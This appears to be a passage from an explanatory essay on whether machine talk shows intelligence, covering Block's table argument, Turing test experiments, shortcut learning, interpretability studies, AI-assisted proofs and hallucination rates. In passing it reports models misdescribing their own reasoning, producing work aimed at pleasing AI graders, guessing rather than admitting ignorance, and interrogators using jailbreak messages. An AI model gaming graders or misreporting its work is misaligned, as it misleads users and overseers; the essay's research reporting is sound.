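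Shieber accepts that argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its target in the same way, as the idea that behaviour could be a "logically sufficient" condition for having a mind. David Deutsch also holds that no behavioural test can define AGI. The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's argument, however, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it, shows that it is unintelligent.

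Block's conclusion does not imply that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. A perfect forgery of a banknote is conceivable, so looking exactly like a banknote is not what makes a piece of paper genuine. A shopkeeper can still learn a lot by looking at a note, and how much depends on how many good forgeries are in circulation. Similarly, the strength of fluent talk as evidence of intelligence depends on how often we meet things that talk fluently without being intelligent, and nobody will ever meet Block's table, because it could not fit in the universe.

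Block wrote that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by looking at how it responds to things, and he claimed only that this can mislead us. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) observes that we all use some form of Turing test on one another, since we could be certain that another body has a mind only by being that body. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, similarly argue that Turing's principle that a machine which does well in his game can think needed to be true only in the actual world, where Block's machine does not exist.

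Philosophers often discuss Block's machine together with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 with a much broader conclusion. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Block objected only to programs that do almost no processing, and rejected Searle's argument against the rest. A program that learned and reasoned could therefore meet Block's objection but not Searle's. McDermott thinks the Chinese Room rests on the fallacy of imagining a person doing the job of one part of a computer, then assuming that the whole computer understands no more than that person would. Even if Searle is right, his argument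 doesn't limit what machines can do, so a program might count as AGI while understanding nothing in his sense.

### Memory and method

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition needed only a small amendment, and that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly without exponential growth in the resources required. Block answered that Dennett had conceded his point, because the amendment was a condition on what happened inside the machine. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) agreed that the condition was internal, but argued that a conversation could show whether a machine met it.

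His argument borrows from a method in computer science by which someone who asks random questions can become almost certain of a fact without seeing an ordinary proof. Suppose the judge draws sequences of remarks at random from all the possible ones and tests the machine on k of them. If the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of the sample, the probability of such a good result from a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible sequences is below

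e^(−k/16)

This probability is about 1 in 500 after 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 after 1,000. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the machine would also do well on remarks the judge never typed. Memorising replies to the sample alone would take little space, but the machine could not have known which remarks the judge would draw. To do so well from memory, it would need stored replies to a large fraction of all possible sequences, and the number of replies needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

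Shieber then asked how long a conversation would have to be before no table could store all the replies it might need. He assumed that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, which is generous, since estimates from current physics are many powers of ten lower. At five bits a word, a table of that size could cover only about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. If the limit were 10^1200 bits, a table could cover about 800 words. A machine that did well in longer tests would have to compress, which means reusing the same stored material and procedures for many different remarks. A child who learns long multiplication compresses in this sense, because she can then work out products she has never memorised.

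The argument still leaves room for shortcuts. Real judges do not pick their remarks at random from everything they could say, and a judge who keeps to subjects the programmer has prepared for learns little. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration. A compact program also need not be intelligent. ELIZA's script is very compact, and although ELIZA fails in open conversation, another compact program might do much better with methods that still fall well short of general intelligence. Shieber assumes, but does not prove, that a machine with a general capacity for conversation and a reasonable amount of storage is intelligent. He says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another might succeed.

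Block had suggested a compromise, a machine with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it would not have to be perfect, because people also misread things, get bored and fail to listen. McDermott doubts that this would work, and gives the example of a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given, while a program that can store a name and insert it in a later reply needs only one set. This removes many branches, but it barely shrinks a table with 10^17,000 positions, and the programmer would still have to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic. McDermott argues that by then the programmer would be doing serious AI research, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a few tricks could replace it.

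*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) discusses an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who drew a different lesson from the table. A table covering every conversation up to a given length would be finite, so a computer could in principle pass any Turing test of limited length. Anyone who thinks that machines can never pass therefore has to argue that every program for the job, not only a table, would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Nobody has proved this, and language models are strong evidence against it. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the model could take in passages more than a thousand words long. A table of the same size, with a single bit for each branch, would be full after about eight words from the judge.

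## How much ordinary talk can be produced without understanding

A program can't store every conversation, but it can store a much smaller record of which words tend to follow which. Jason Hutchens's contest program used such a record to make up sentences when it had no prepared reply. In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people often talk in much the same way, and that most polite conversation requires little more.

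### Babbling

Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing how to correlate words: which word is likely to come first, which second word goes best with it, which third word fits those two, and so on. He calls these levels correlation orders. Suppose a program has read only six remarks: "The weather is nice", "The food is nice", "His garden is nice", "My mother is ill", "Her mother is ill" and "How is your mother". It must guess the next word after "My mother is".

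| Preceding words the program uses | Best guess | Support in the six remarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | is | 6 of all 24 words |
| "is" | nice | 3 of 6 cases |
| "mother is" | ill | 2 of 2 cases |

Two preceding words are enough here. But if the text reads "My mother has made a full recovery. Now my mother is", the program will still guess "ill", because "recovery" is five words back. Counting longer sequences soon stops working, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 possible sequences of five words, and no library contains more than a tiny fraction of them. To get the sentence right, a program needs to connect recovery with health, whatever the wording. Hanson calls this kind of knowledge a "deep" structure and says its effects look like very high-order correlations.

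Hanson uses the word "babbling" for any style of talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations. His examples are remarks about the weather, a mother's illness or the other political party, most inspirational lectures, and what public intellectuals say about subjects they don't understand, such as quantum mechanics. People can also babble on a larger scale, when they know what kind of sentence usually follows another. Hanson doesn't think babbling is meaningless, and it can comfort or entertain people, but he complains that listeners who know little about a subject often mistake it for understanding.

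Hanson's main evidence was eighteen years of marking students' work. He tried to teach a structure of concepts, but thought the median student mostly learned which words go together and which combinations sound good. An ordinary essay question does not reveal which of the two a student has learned. He tests for this with exam questions whose correct answer differs from the one the usual associations suggest, and he reports that most students get them wrong. In economics, an examiner might ask whether a cinema should charge more for tickets after its rent has doubled. Most people associate higher costs with higher prices, so a babbler says yes. A student who understands the theory notices that the rent is the same however many tickets the cinema sells, so the most profitable price has not changed.

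Showing a cow detector a cow on a beach uses the same method to reveal whether it relies on the background. Hanson gives no figures, though, and a wrong answer shows only that the student has not understood that subject.

### Skimming and reading closely

In 2019 OpenAI published samples from GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text it was given. Sarah Constantin, a writer with graduate training in mathematics, discussed them in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). The samples all looked normal to her when she skimmed them, but she found that they didn't make sense when she read them closely. A news story about unicorns named the animals after their "distinctive horn" and gave them four horns in the next sentence. In an imitation of Tolkien, the morning mist cleared and "the day turned to dusk". She read a passage on Spanish history with interest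 and found it absurd, but noticed nothing wrong with one about video games, which bored her. Some of her acquaintances found no flaws even when they looked for them. OpenAI had picked good samples, so typical output was presumably worse.

Constantin also noticed that she could not tell from casual conversation how well people reason. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright and impressive, but most of them could not solve a simple mathematical problem. Those who solved it had seemed no brighter than the rest. She had also taught schoolteachers who were witty and warm but did very badly on her tests. She concluded that a machine needs no reasoning ability to fool readers who aren't concentrating.

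This surprised some of her readers. One commenter claimed to be able to rank new classmates by intelligence within a day or so, and recalled that the school's tests had matched the ranking years later, except for a few people, mostly quiet ones. The commenter admitted that selective memory might explain this. Constantin replied that such people might be asking "probing questions", an informal version of the problems she had set at interviews, while she avoided anything that might make a new acquaintance uncomfortable. Another commenter objected to judging people by mathematics, since many reason informally and see little benefit in learning formal reasoning. Hanson's students might likewise have guessed because the subject did not seem worth the effort.

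Both essays are now out of date about what machines can do. Constantin thought that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning, and Hanson expected machines' babbling to improve slowly. Language models have since solved new mathematical problems and written working software, where an answer that merely sounds likely usually fails. Whether they reason as people do is a separate dispute. Hanson did foresee that students would hand in machine-written essays.

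Close reading is also a much less reliable way to tell a machine's writing from a person's than it was. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected written answers to questions about short stories that involved deception, irony or misunderstanding, then showed judges one answer by a person and one by a language model. More than 3,800 people took part. On a scale where 0 means guessing, judges asked to pick the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against its successor, GPT-5. Judges asked to pick the machine's answer did somewhat better, scoring 1.36 and 0.77.

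A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still identified the source in 92.5 per cent of the GPT-5 comparisons, down from 98.3 per cent with GPT-4. GPT-5 itself, as a judge, scored about 2. People read the same text and missed most of the clues. GPT-2 had got the style right but the sense wrong, whereas GPT-5 could be identified by small features of its style.

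### Five minutes with a stranger

Unlike a reader of a finished text, someone in a live conversation can ask probing questions. Jones and Bergen, the cognitive scientists whose 2025 preprint reported the 73 per cent result, published the full study in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Participants played four games as interrogator and four as the human partner. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

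The four programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, which served as a check that the interrogators could spot a weak program. The language models received written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation. The basic prompt said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also instructed the model to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

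The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. A program that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
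| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against, who convinced the interrogator they were human only 27 per cent of the time. LLaMa's overall score was close to chance.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to talk for fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The conversations were nearly three times as long as before, with a median of 22 messages, but interrogators still could not reliably identify either language model.

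Most interrogators asked few questions that would be hard for a program with no understanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish against his own program in 1991. Jones and Bergen caution that these methods may have been popular with people who were already good at the game. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

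When asked for their reasons, interrogators most often mentioned a partner's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went. They were more accurate when they relied on how a partner handled questions, or when they judged a partner to be human because it did not know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

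Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and specifically how well a partner fits the interrogator's expectations of people and machines. This fits the results, in which ELIZA and GPT-4o scored nearly the same although only GPT-4o could explain physics and write programs. The test is therefore a poor measure of what they can do. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern AI would not be so rude.

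The effect of the persona raises the suspicion that the language models passed by a superficial trick. Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks alone cannot win, because a program has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This is only partly convincing, because a program can beat a person on style if interrogators decide mainly by style. A few lines about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving it any new abilities. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the human partners might also have done better if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Still, the model had to stay in character on any subject the interrogator raised, which Eugene Goostman's programmers managed only by making him a child with poor English.

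### Stricter tests

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Turing's design. It compared games in which a computer took part with games in which a man imitated a woman, and set no time limit. The computer ran GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. All but one participant correctly identified the computer.

The model and its instructions probably explain more of these interrogators' success than the unlimited time they had. GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed when Jones and Bergen tripled the length of their games. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen note that earlier three-party tests of older models also had detection rates above 90 per cent. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

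Other evidence suggests that length alone does little to help people tell humans from machines. In the fifteen-minute games, interrogators were no more accurate when the players exchanged more messages. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to distinguish real social-media discussions from simulated ones and found no significant effect of length.

People do better against weaker models. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and programs together in groups of four for three minutes and asked everyone to say who was human. The 17 people, 13 of whom had a background in computing, were 72 per cent accurate. The programs were small models that anyone can download. Their messages were more than three times as long as the humans' and had about half as many spelling mistakes. The task does not seem to be easy with speech either. In *Human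 or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time.

None of this shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do against expert judges with plenty of time. Jones and Bergen leave conversations of an hour or more, and judges who specialise in AI or psychology, for future work. A shortcut would be more likely to fail under those conditions than in a short chat between strangers.

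### Small talk, argument, problems and memories

A program can show that a kind of talk doesn't require understanding only if the program itself has none, and people disagree about how much language models have. Simple programs provide less disputed evidence, which for small talk supports Hanson less than the headlines about the Turing test suggest. ELIZA lost about four games in five, although most interrogators only wanted to chat. Hutchens's record of word sequences needed jokes and prepared answers as well. The programs that passed were huge neural networks that had learned far more than which word tends to follow the last two.

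Hanson's claim is easier to defend if he means that small talk reveals little about the speaker. People have written a great deal about the weather and being in love, and language models have learned from that writing. In *Human or Not?*, an online game that Di Maio and colleagues describe, more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats, and those who were talking to a program recognised it only 60 per cent of the time. Few people would say that GPT-4.5 could do the full range of human mental work, yet it passed for a person more often than real people did. Five minutes of pleasant conversation should therefore barely raise our estimate of how likely a machine is to have general intelligence.

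A sustained argument is harder, because each remark has to be consistent with the speaker's earlier ones and answer the other person's last one. GPT-2 could contradict itself within two sentences. Current models are far more consistent, but a friendly fifteen-minute chat is not a severe test of this, and a quarrel, as MGonz showed, is hardly a test at all. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from an experiment in which a program imitated one of the researchers in front of his friends. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it did not react, because the real man "would've pushed back". Others noticed that it repeated itself, or answered several messages at once with a kind of closing summary. The program used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model much less capable than those of 2026, and its instructions to stay on the topic may have discouraged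 it from arguing. It is still largely unknown how long a program without understanding could keep up a serious argument.

Babbling should fail on new problems, since a question nobody has asked before has no usual answer to imitate. Hanson's exam question and the problems Constantin set her job applicants both rely on this. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes building such demands into the test, with experts as judges and practical tasks such as composing a presentation or building a website. An interrogator could learn a good deal about a machine's abilities from these tasks, but they have become a poor way to find out whether it is a machine. Strong models can now solve problems that most people can't, so an interrogator who gets an excellent answer may reasonably suspect a computer. A machine could still hide by answering slowly and making mistakes, like Turing's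 imaginary player, who took thirty seconds over a sum and got it wrong.

Shared history gives people who know each other a further advantage. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to make several versions of a small language model imitate that person. Judges ranked the imitations alongside the volunteer's real replies. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, ranked some imitations above the real replies, while seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real replies first most often. Further training on the messages mainly helped with style, while letting the model look up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences.

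Wellyanto and colleagues tested live conversation with a program that imitated one of their colleagues and could search 434,085 messages from his archive. The judges were friends who had known him for two to thirteen years, and they had ten minutes to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When the program competed with another friend who was imitating him, judges took the program for the real man in 7 of 10 games. When it competed with the man himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The set topic also kept judges away from the most revealing questions, such as what one of them had given him for his birthday.

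Even so, shared memories came up. One judge recognised his friend after a mention of New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The program was given the same exchange but did not respond to the reference. An intelligent stranger who didn't know about the party would probably have missed it too. Questions about the past can expose an impostor, but a wrong answer may show only that the speaker wasn't there.

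## Whether language models rely on shortcuts

A conversation doesn't show how a program produces its replies. To find out, researchers can change the test so that easy cues point to the wrong answer, or trace the steps inside the network that lead to its output.

### Tests with misleading cues

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, to show how networks learn shortcuts, which are rules that fail when conditions change. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could sort these pictures perfectly, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than chance, so it had learned to use position, which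 worked as well as shape during training.

Shortcuts can do more harm in medicine. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues warn that collecting more data rarely removes such cues. They also advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903. Rats in one maze, for example, found their way by the smell of the paint, although they seemed to be telling apart very similar colours that their eyes should hardly have been able to distinguish.

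*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether programs use shortcuts to judge if one sentence follows from another. The test is now mainly of historical interest. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A program can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. In the standard training collection, 2,158 examples supported this assumption and only 261 contradicted it. But it fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words and does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

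McCoy and colleagues used templates to produce the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS, and in half of them this rule or a similar one gives the wrong answer. BERT, a Google language model that was among the best of its day, scored 84 per cent on the standard test. On the misleading half of HANS, BERT and three other programs mostly scored below 10 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. BERT got every pair wrong in which the second sentence swapped the two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Scores so far below chance suggest that the programs were following a wrong rule, because a program that just couldn't interpret the sentences would get about half of the pairs right.

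Retraining largely fixed the problem. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the types found in HANS to the training data, about 8 per cent of its original size, and most of the programs then did very well on HANS. Retraining worked less well when the researchers left some types out. BERT handled several of the missing types, but the added examples still included many passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence. After training on these, BERT gave the wrong answer to every passive pair in which the second sentence did follow, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

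BERT had less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful, but as with the Winograd schemas, testers can only check for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

### Inside the network

Looking inside a network can reveal methods that nobody thought to test for. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked inside four language models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, to see how they do simple sums. It investigated whether the models had learned a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or had memorised the answers.

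Their main method was to copy outputs inside the network from one run to another. They ran a model on a sum such as 226 − 68 and on an unrelated one such as 21 + 17. Then they ran the first sum again, but replaced the output of one part of the network with that part's output from the second sum. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the part mattered to the answer. In each of the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons (the network's individual calculating units), or roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to produce the right answers.

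Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. The answer, 158, gets the highest score because it fits several patterns at once, though no single neuron produces it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, as distinct from a general procedure or a stored list. They classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons this way, but their criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if its activity overlapped with a pattern by more than 60 per cent.

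The models had to answer immediately with a single token, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model writes out its working or runs code, as current models commonly do. The researchers also traced only sums that the models got right.

Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how it adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, and another works out only its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model can evidently misdescribe how it reached a correct answer.

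The same researchers traced how the model completes a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and replacing it with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They also found signs of planning in rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before it had written any of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", so the early activity helped shape the line. A comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the work, points out that the model has to settle on the word "astronomer" before it can choose correctly between "a" and "an", so even training on the next word rewards a little planning.

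Planning a rhyme takes more than babbling, Hanson's word for talk based mostly on which words go together. But the plan covers a single line of verse, and the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other evidence shows that a network can predict very well and still miss the principle behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the orbits of planets. It learned to predict their paths accurately. The researchers then gave it a small amount of information about the forces on planets and examined how it extended this to new cases, because the way a model fills gaps reveals what it assumes. Newton's law of gravity says that the force between two bodies is

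F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter of the force. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions, they got a nonsensical one. They also found that models which do better on this kind of probe do better when they receive further training on related tasks, so the missing law has practical costs.

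The network was about the size of GPT-2 and had learned only from orbits, so the result does not show how a model that has also read physics textbooks would do. *From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up from February 2026, asks why the network did not learn gravity even after training on 20 billion tokens. Its subtitle points to "inductive biases", which are assumptions in a model's design or training that make it favour some solutions over others. One example is how much of the past a network can see. With a long stretch of orbit in view, it can continue the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler could before anyone had a theory of gravity. With only the last few positions, it has to work out how the planet's speed and direction are changing, which depends on the force. If such choices decide what a network learns, the 2025 failure reflects the researchers' setup more than a limit on all networks.

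### Proofs that nobody could look up

These studies explain small pieces of behaviour, mostly in old or small models. Two mathematical results from late 2026 are evidence of what the strongest models can do when there is no existing answer to retrieve.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note rather than an ordinary paper, along with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

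Such a check is of little use if the code proves the wrong statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore sets out four criteria. The formal statement must express the hypothesis correctly, the code must compile, the theorem it proves must be exactly that statement, and proof-checking programs must accept the proof. Lean's users confirmed all four within about a day. Rubinstein ran separate checks on the University of Waterloo's computers and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

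Claude had expert help with the proof. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so the model apparently did most of the last part. The proof also builds on published theorems, which Rubinstein has begun to list. People were certain that the proof was correct before they could follow it. By 22 November, Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages and still assumed thirteen statements without proof.

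People seem to have contributed less to the second result. On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space linearly. When a ball rotates, most of its points move, but the line through its poles stays in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must similarly keep some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, within itself. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. The argument is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

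According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the paper and the Lean version, while Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Three separate proof checkers accepted the proof. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples on Banach spaces, a broader class, and a model could have copied one of those.

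No stored answer existed for either proof, so the results refute the view that language models only retrieve what people have written. The models may still work by heuristics, because a checker can turn unreliable guesses into reliable results. If a proof needs 100 steps and a program proposes a valid step half the time, its chance of getting all 100 right without checks is about 1 in 10^30. If a checker rejects each invalid step at once, the program needs two attempts per step on average, or about 200 in all.

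However, a checker verifies only that a step is valid, and most valid steps don't lead anywhere useful. The program or a mathematician still needs good judgement about which direction to take. Two successes also don't give a success rate, because we would need to know how many other open problems the models tried and failed to solve.

### Guessing and other failures

Models of the same generation still make up facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions from many fields and measures how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

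incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore excludes questions the model got right and measures the share of the rest that it answered wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

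| Model | Company | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 per cent of the questions right, so its rate of 11 per cent applies only to the other 42 per cent and comes to fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.2 got the most right, 79 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than half of the 21 it did not get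 right.

Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance seem to be largely separate. One of the lowest rates, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the usual way of grading, which gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one. Under that scheme, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is always better than silence. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns

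p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and is worth making only if it is more likely right than wrong. Students guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason. Google's low rates suggest that frequent guessing owes more to how companies train their models than to any fixed limit on what language models can do.

Published hallucination rates also depend on who measures them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent about two hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 50 per cent. OpenAI's figures may not contradict that result, because a rate calculated over all of a model's answers would be far lower than one calculated over only its failures, but the two companies' rates should not be compared directly.

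Some remaining failures involve judgement more than facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it describes a familiar kind of shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could not lose.

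### Can shortcuts add up to general ability?

Language models could have general ability even if they work largely by combining an enormous number of heuristics. When Claude adds numbers, for example, it combines a rough estimate with a rule about last digits. Neither is enough alone, but together they give the exact answer whenever the estimate is close enough. Also, a shortcut by definition fails when the cases change, so a collection of shortcuts that kept working however the cases changed would not itself be a shortcut.

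People take shortcuts too, so taking shortcuts does not rule out general intelligence. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the HANS sentences to 95 people recruited online, who got only 76 per cent right. They also describe an earlier experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. People also recognise objects faster in surroundings where they expect to see them.

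But people and the programs of 2019 made different mistakes. The online participants were about equally accurate when the right answer was yes (75 per cent) and when it was no (77 per cent), while the programs got nearly all the yes questions right and nearly all the no questions wrong. So people were probably not following the same rule as the programs. Three linguists scored 97 per cent, which suggests that knowledge or care can prevent most of the errors. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects much better than networks do when the usual background is missing.

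A more serious objection to relying on many shortcuts is that they may all fail at once. If five rules each failed independently on a fifth of new cases, all five would fail together in only 1 case in 3,125. But rules learned from the same data are unlikely to fail independently. If all five depend in some way on cows standing on grass, they will all fail on a cow on a beach. The model also needs a way to decide which rule to trust in an unfamiliar case, and if that is another shortcut, it may fail on the same cases. BERT's retraining showed that fixing one kind of failure can cause another.

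Heuristics also have a limited range. To add two ten-digit numbers the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, a network would need an estimate within 5 of a sum in the billions. The column method works for numbers of any length, and a model can use it without having it in its neurons, by writing the method down and following it one column at a time. Each step needs only the sum of two digits and perhaps a carried 1. Similarly, the clerk who worked Turing's paper machine only had to follow one instruction after another. A system with good heuristics for single steps could in this way carry out procedures that solve problems far beyond the range of the heuristics alone.

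Errors would still accumulate. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a procedure of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. To be useful over long tasks, the system has to detect and correct its mistakes, whether one model does the checking or a team of AI agents shares it.

Enough shortcuts, combined with a way to follow general procedures and catch errors, could probably add up to a very wide range of abilities. Whether that range would count as general depends partly on whether generality is one capacity or many. In mathematics, a program like Lean can catch the errors, and the proofs of 2026 show how much a model can do with that help. No such program can check whether a model has understood what a user meant. And when a model answers a factual question from memory, it often has nothing to check the answer against.

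## Whether general intelligence is one thing

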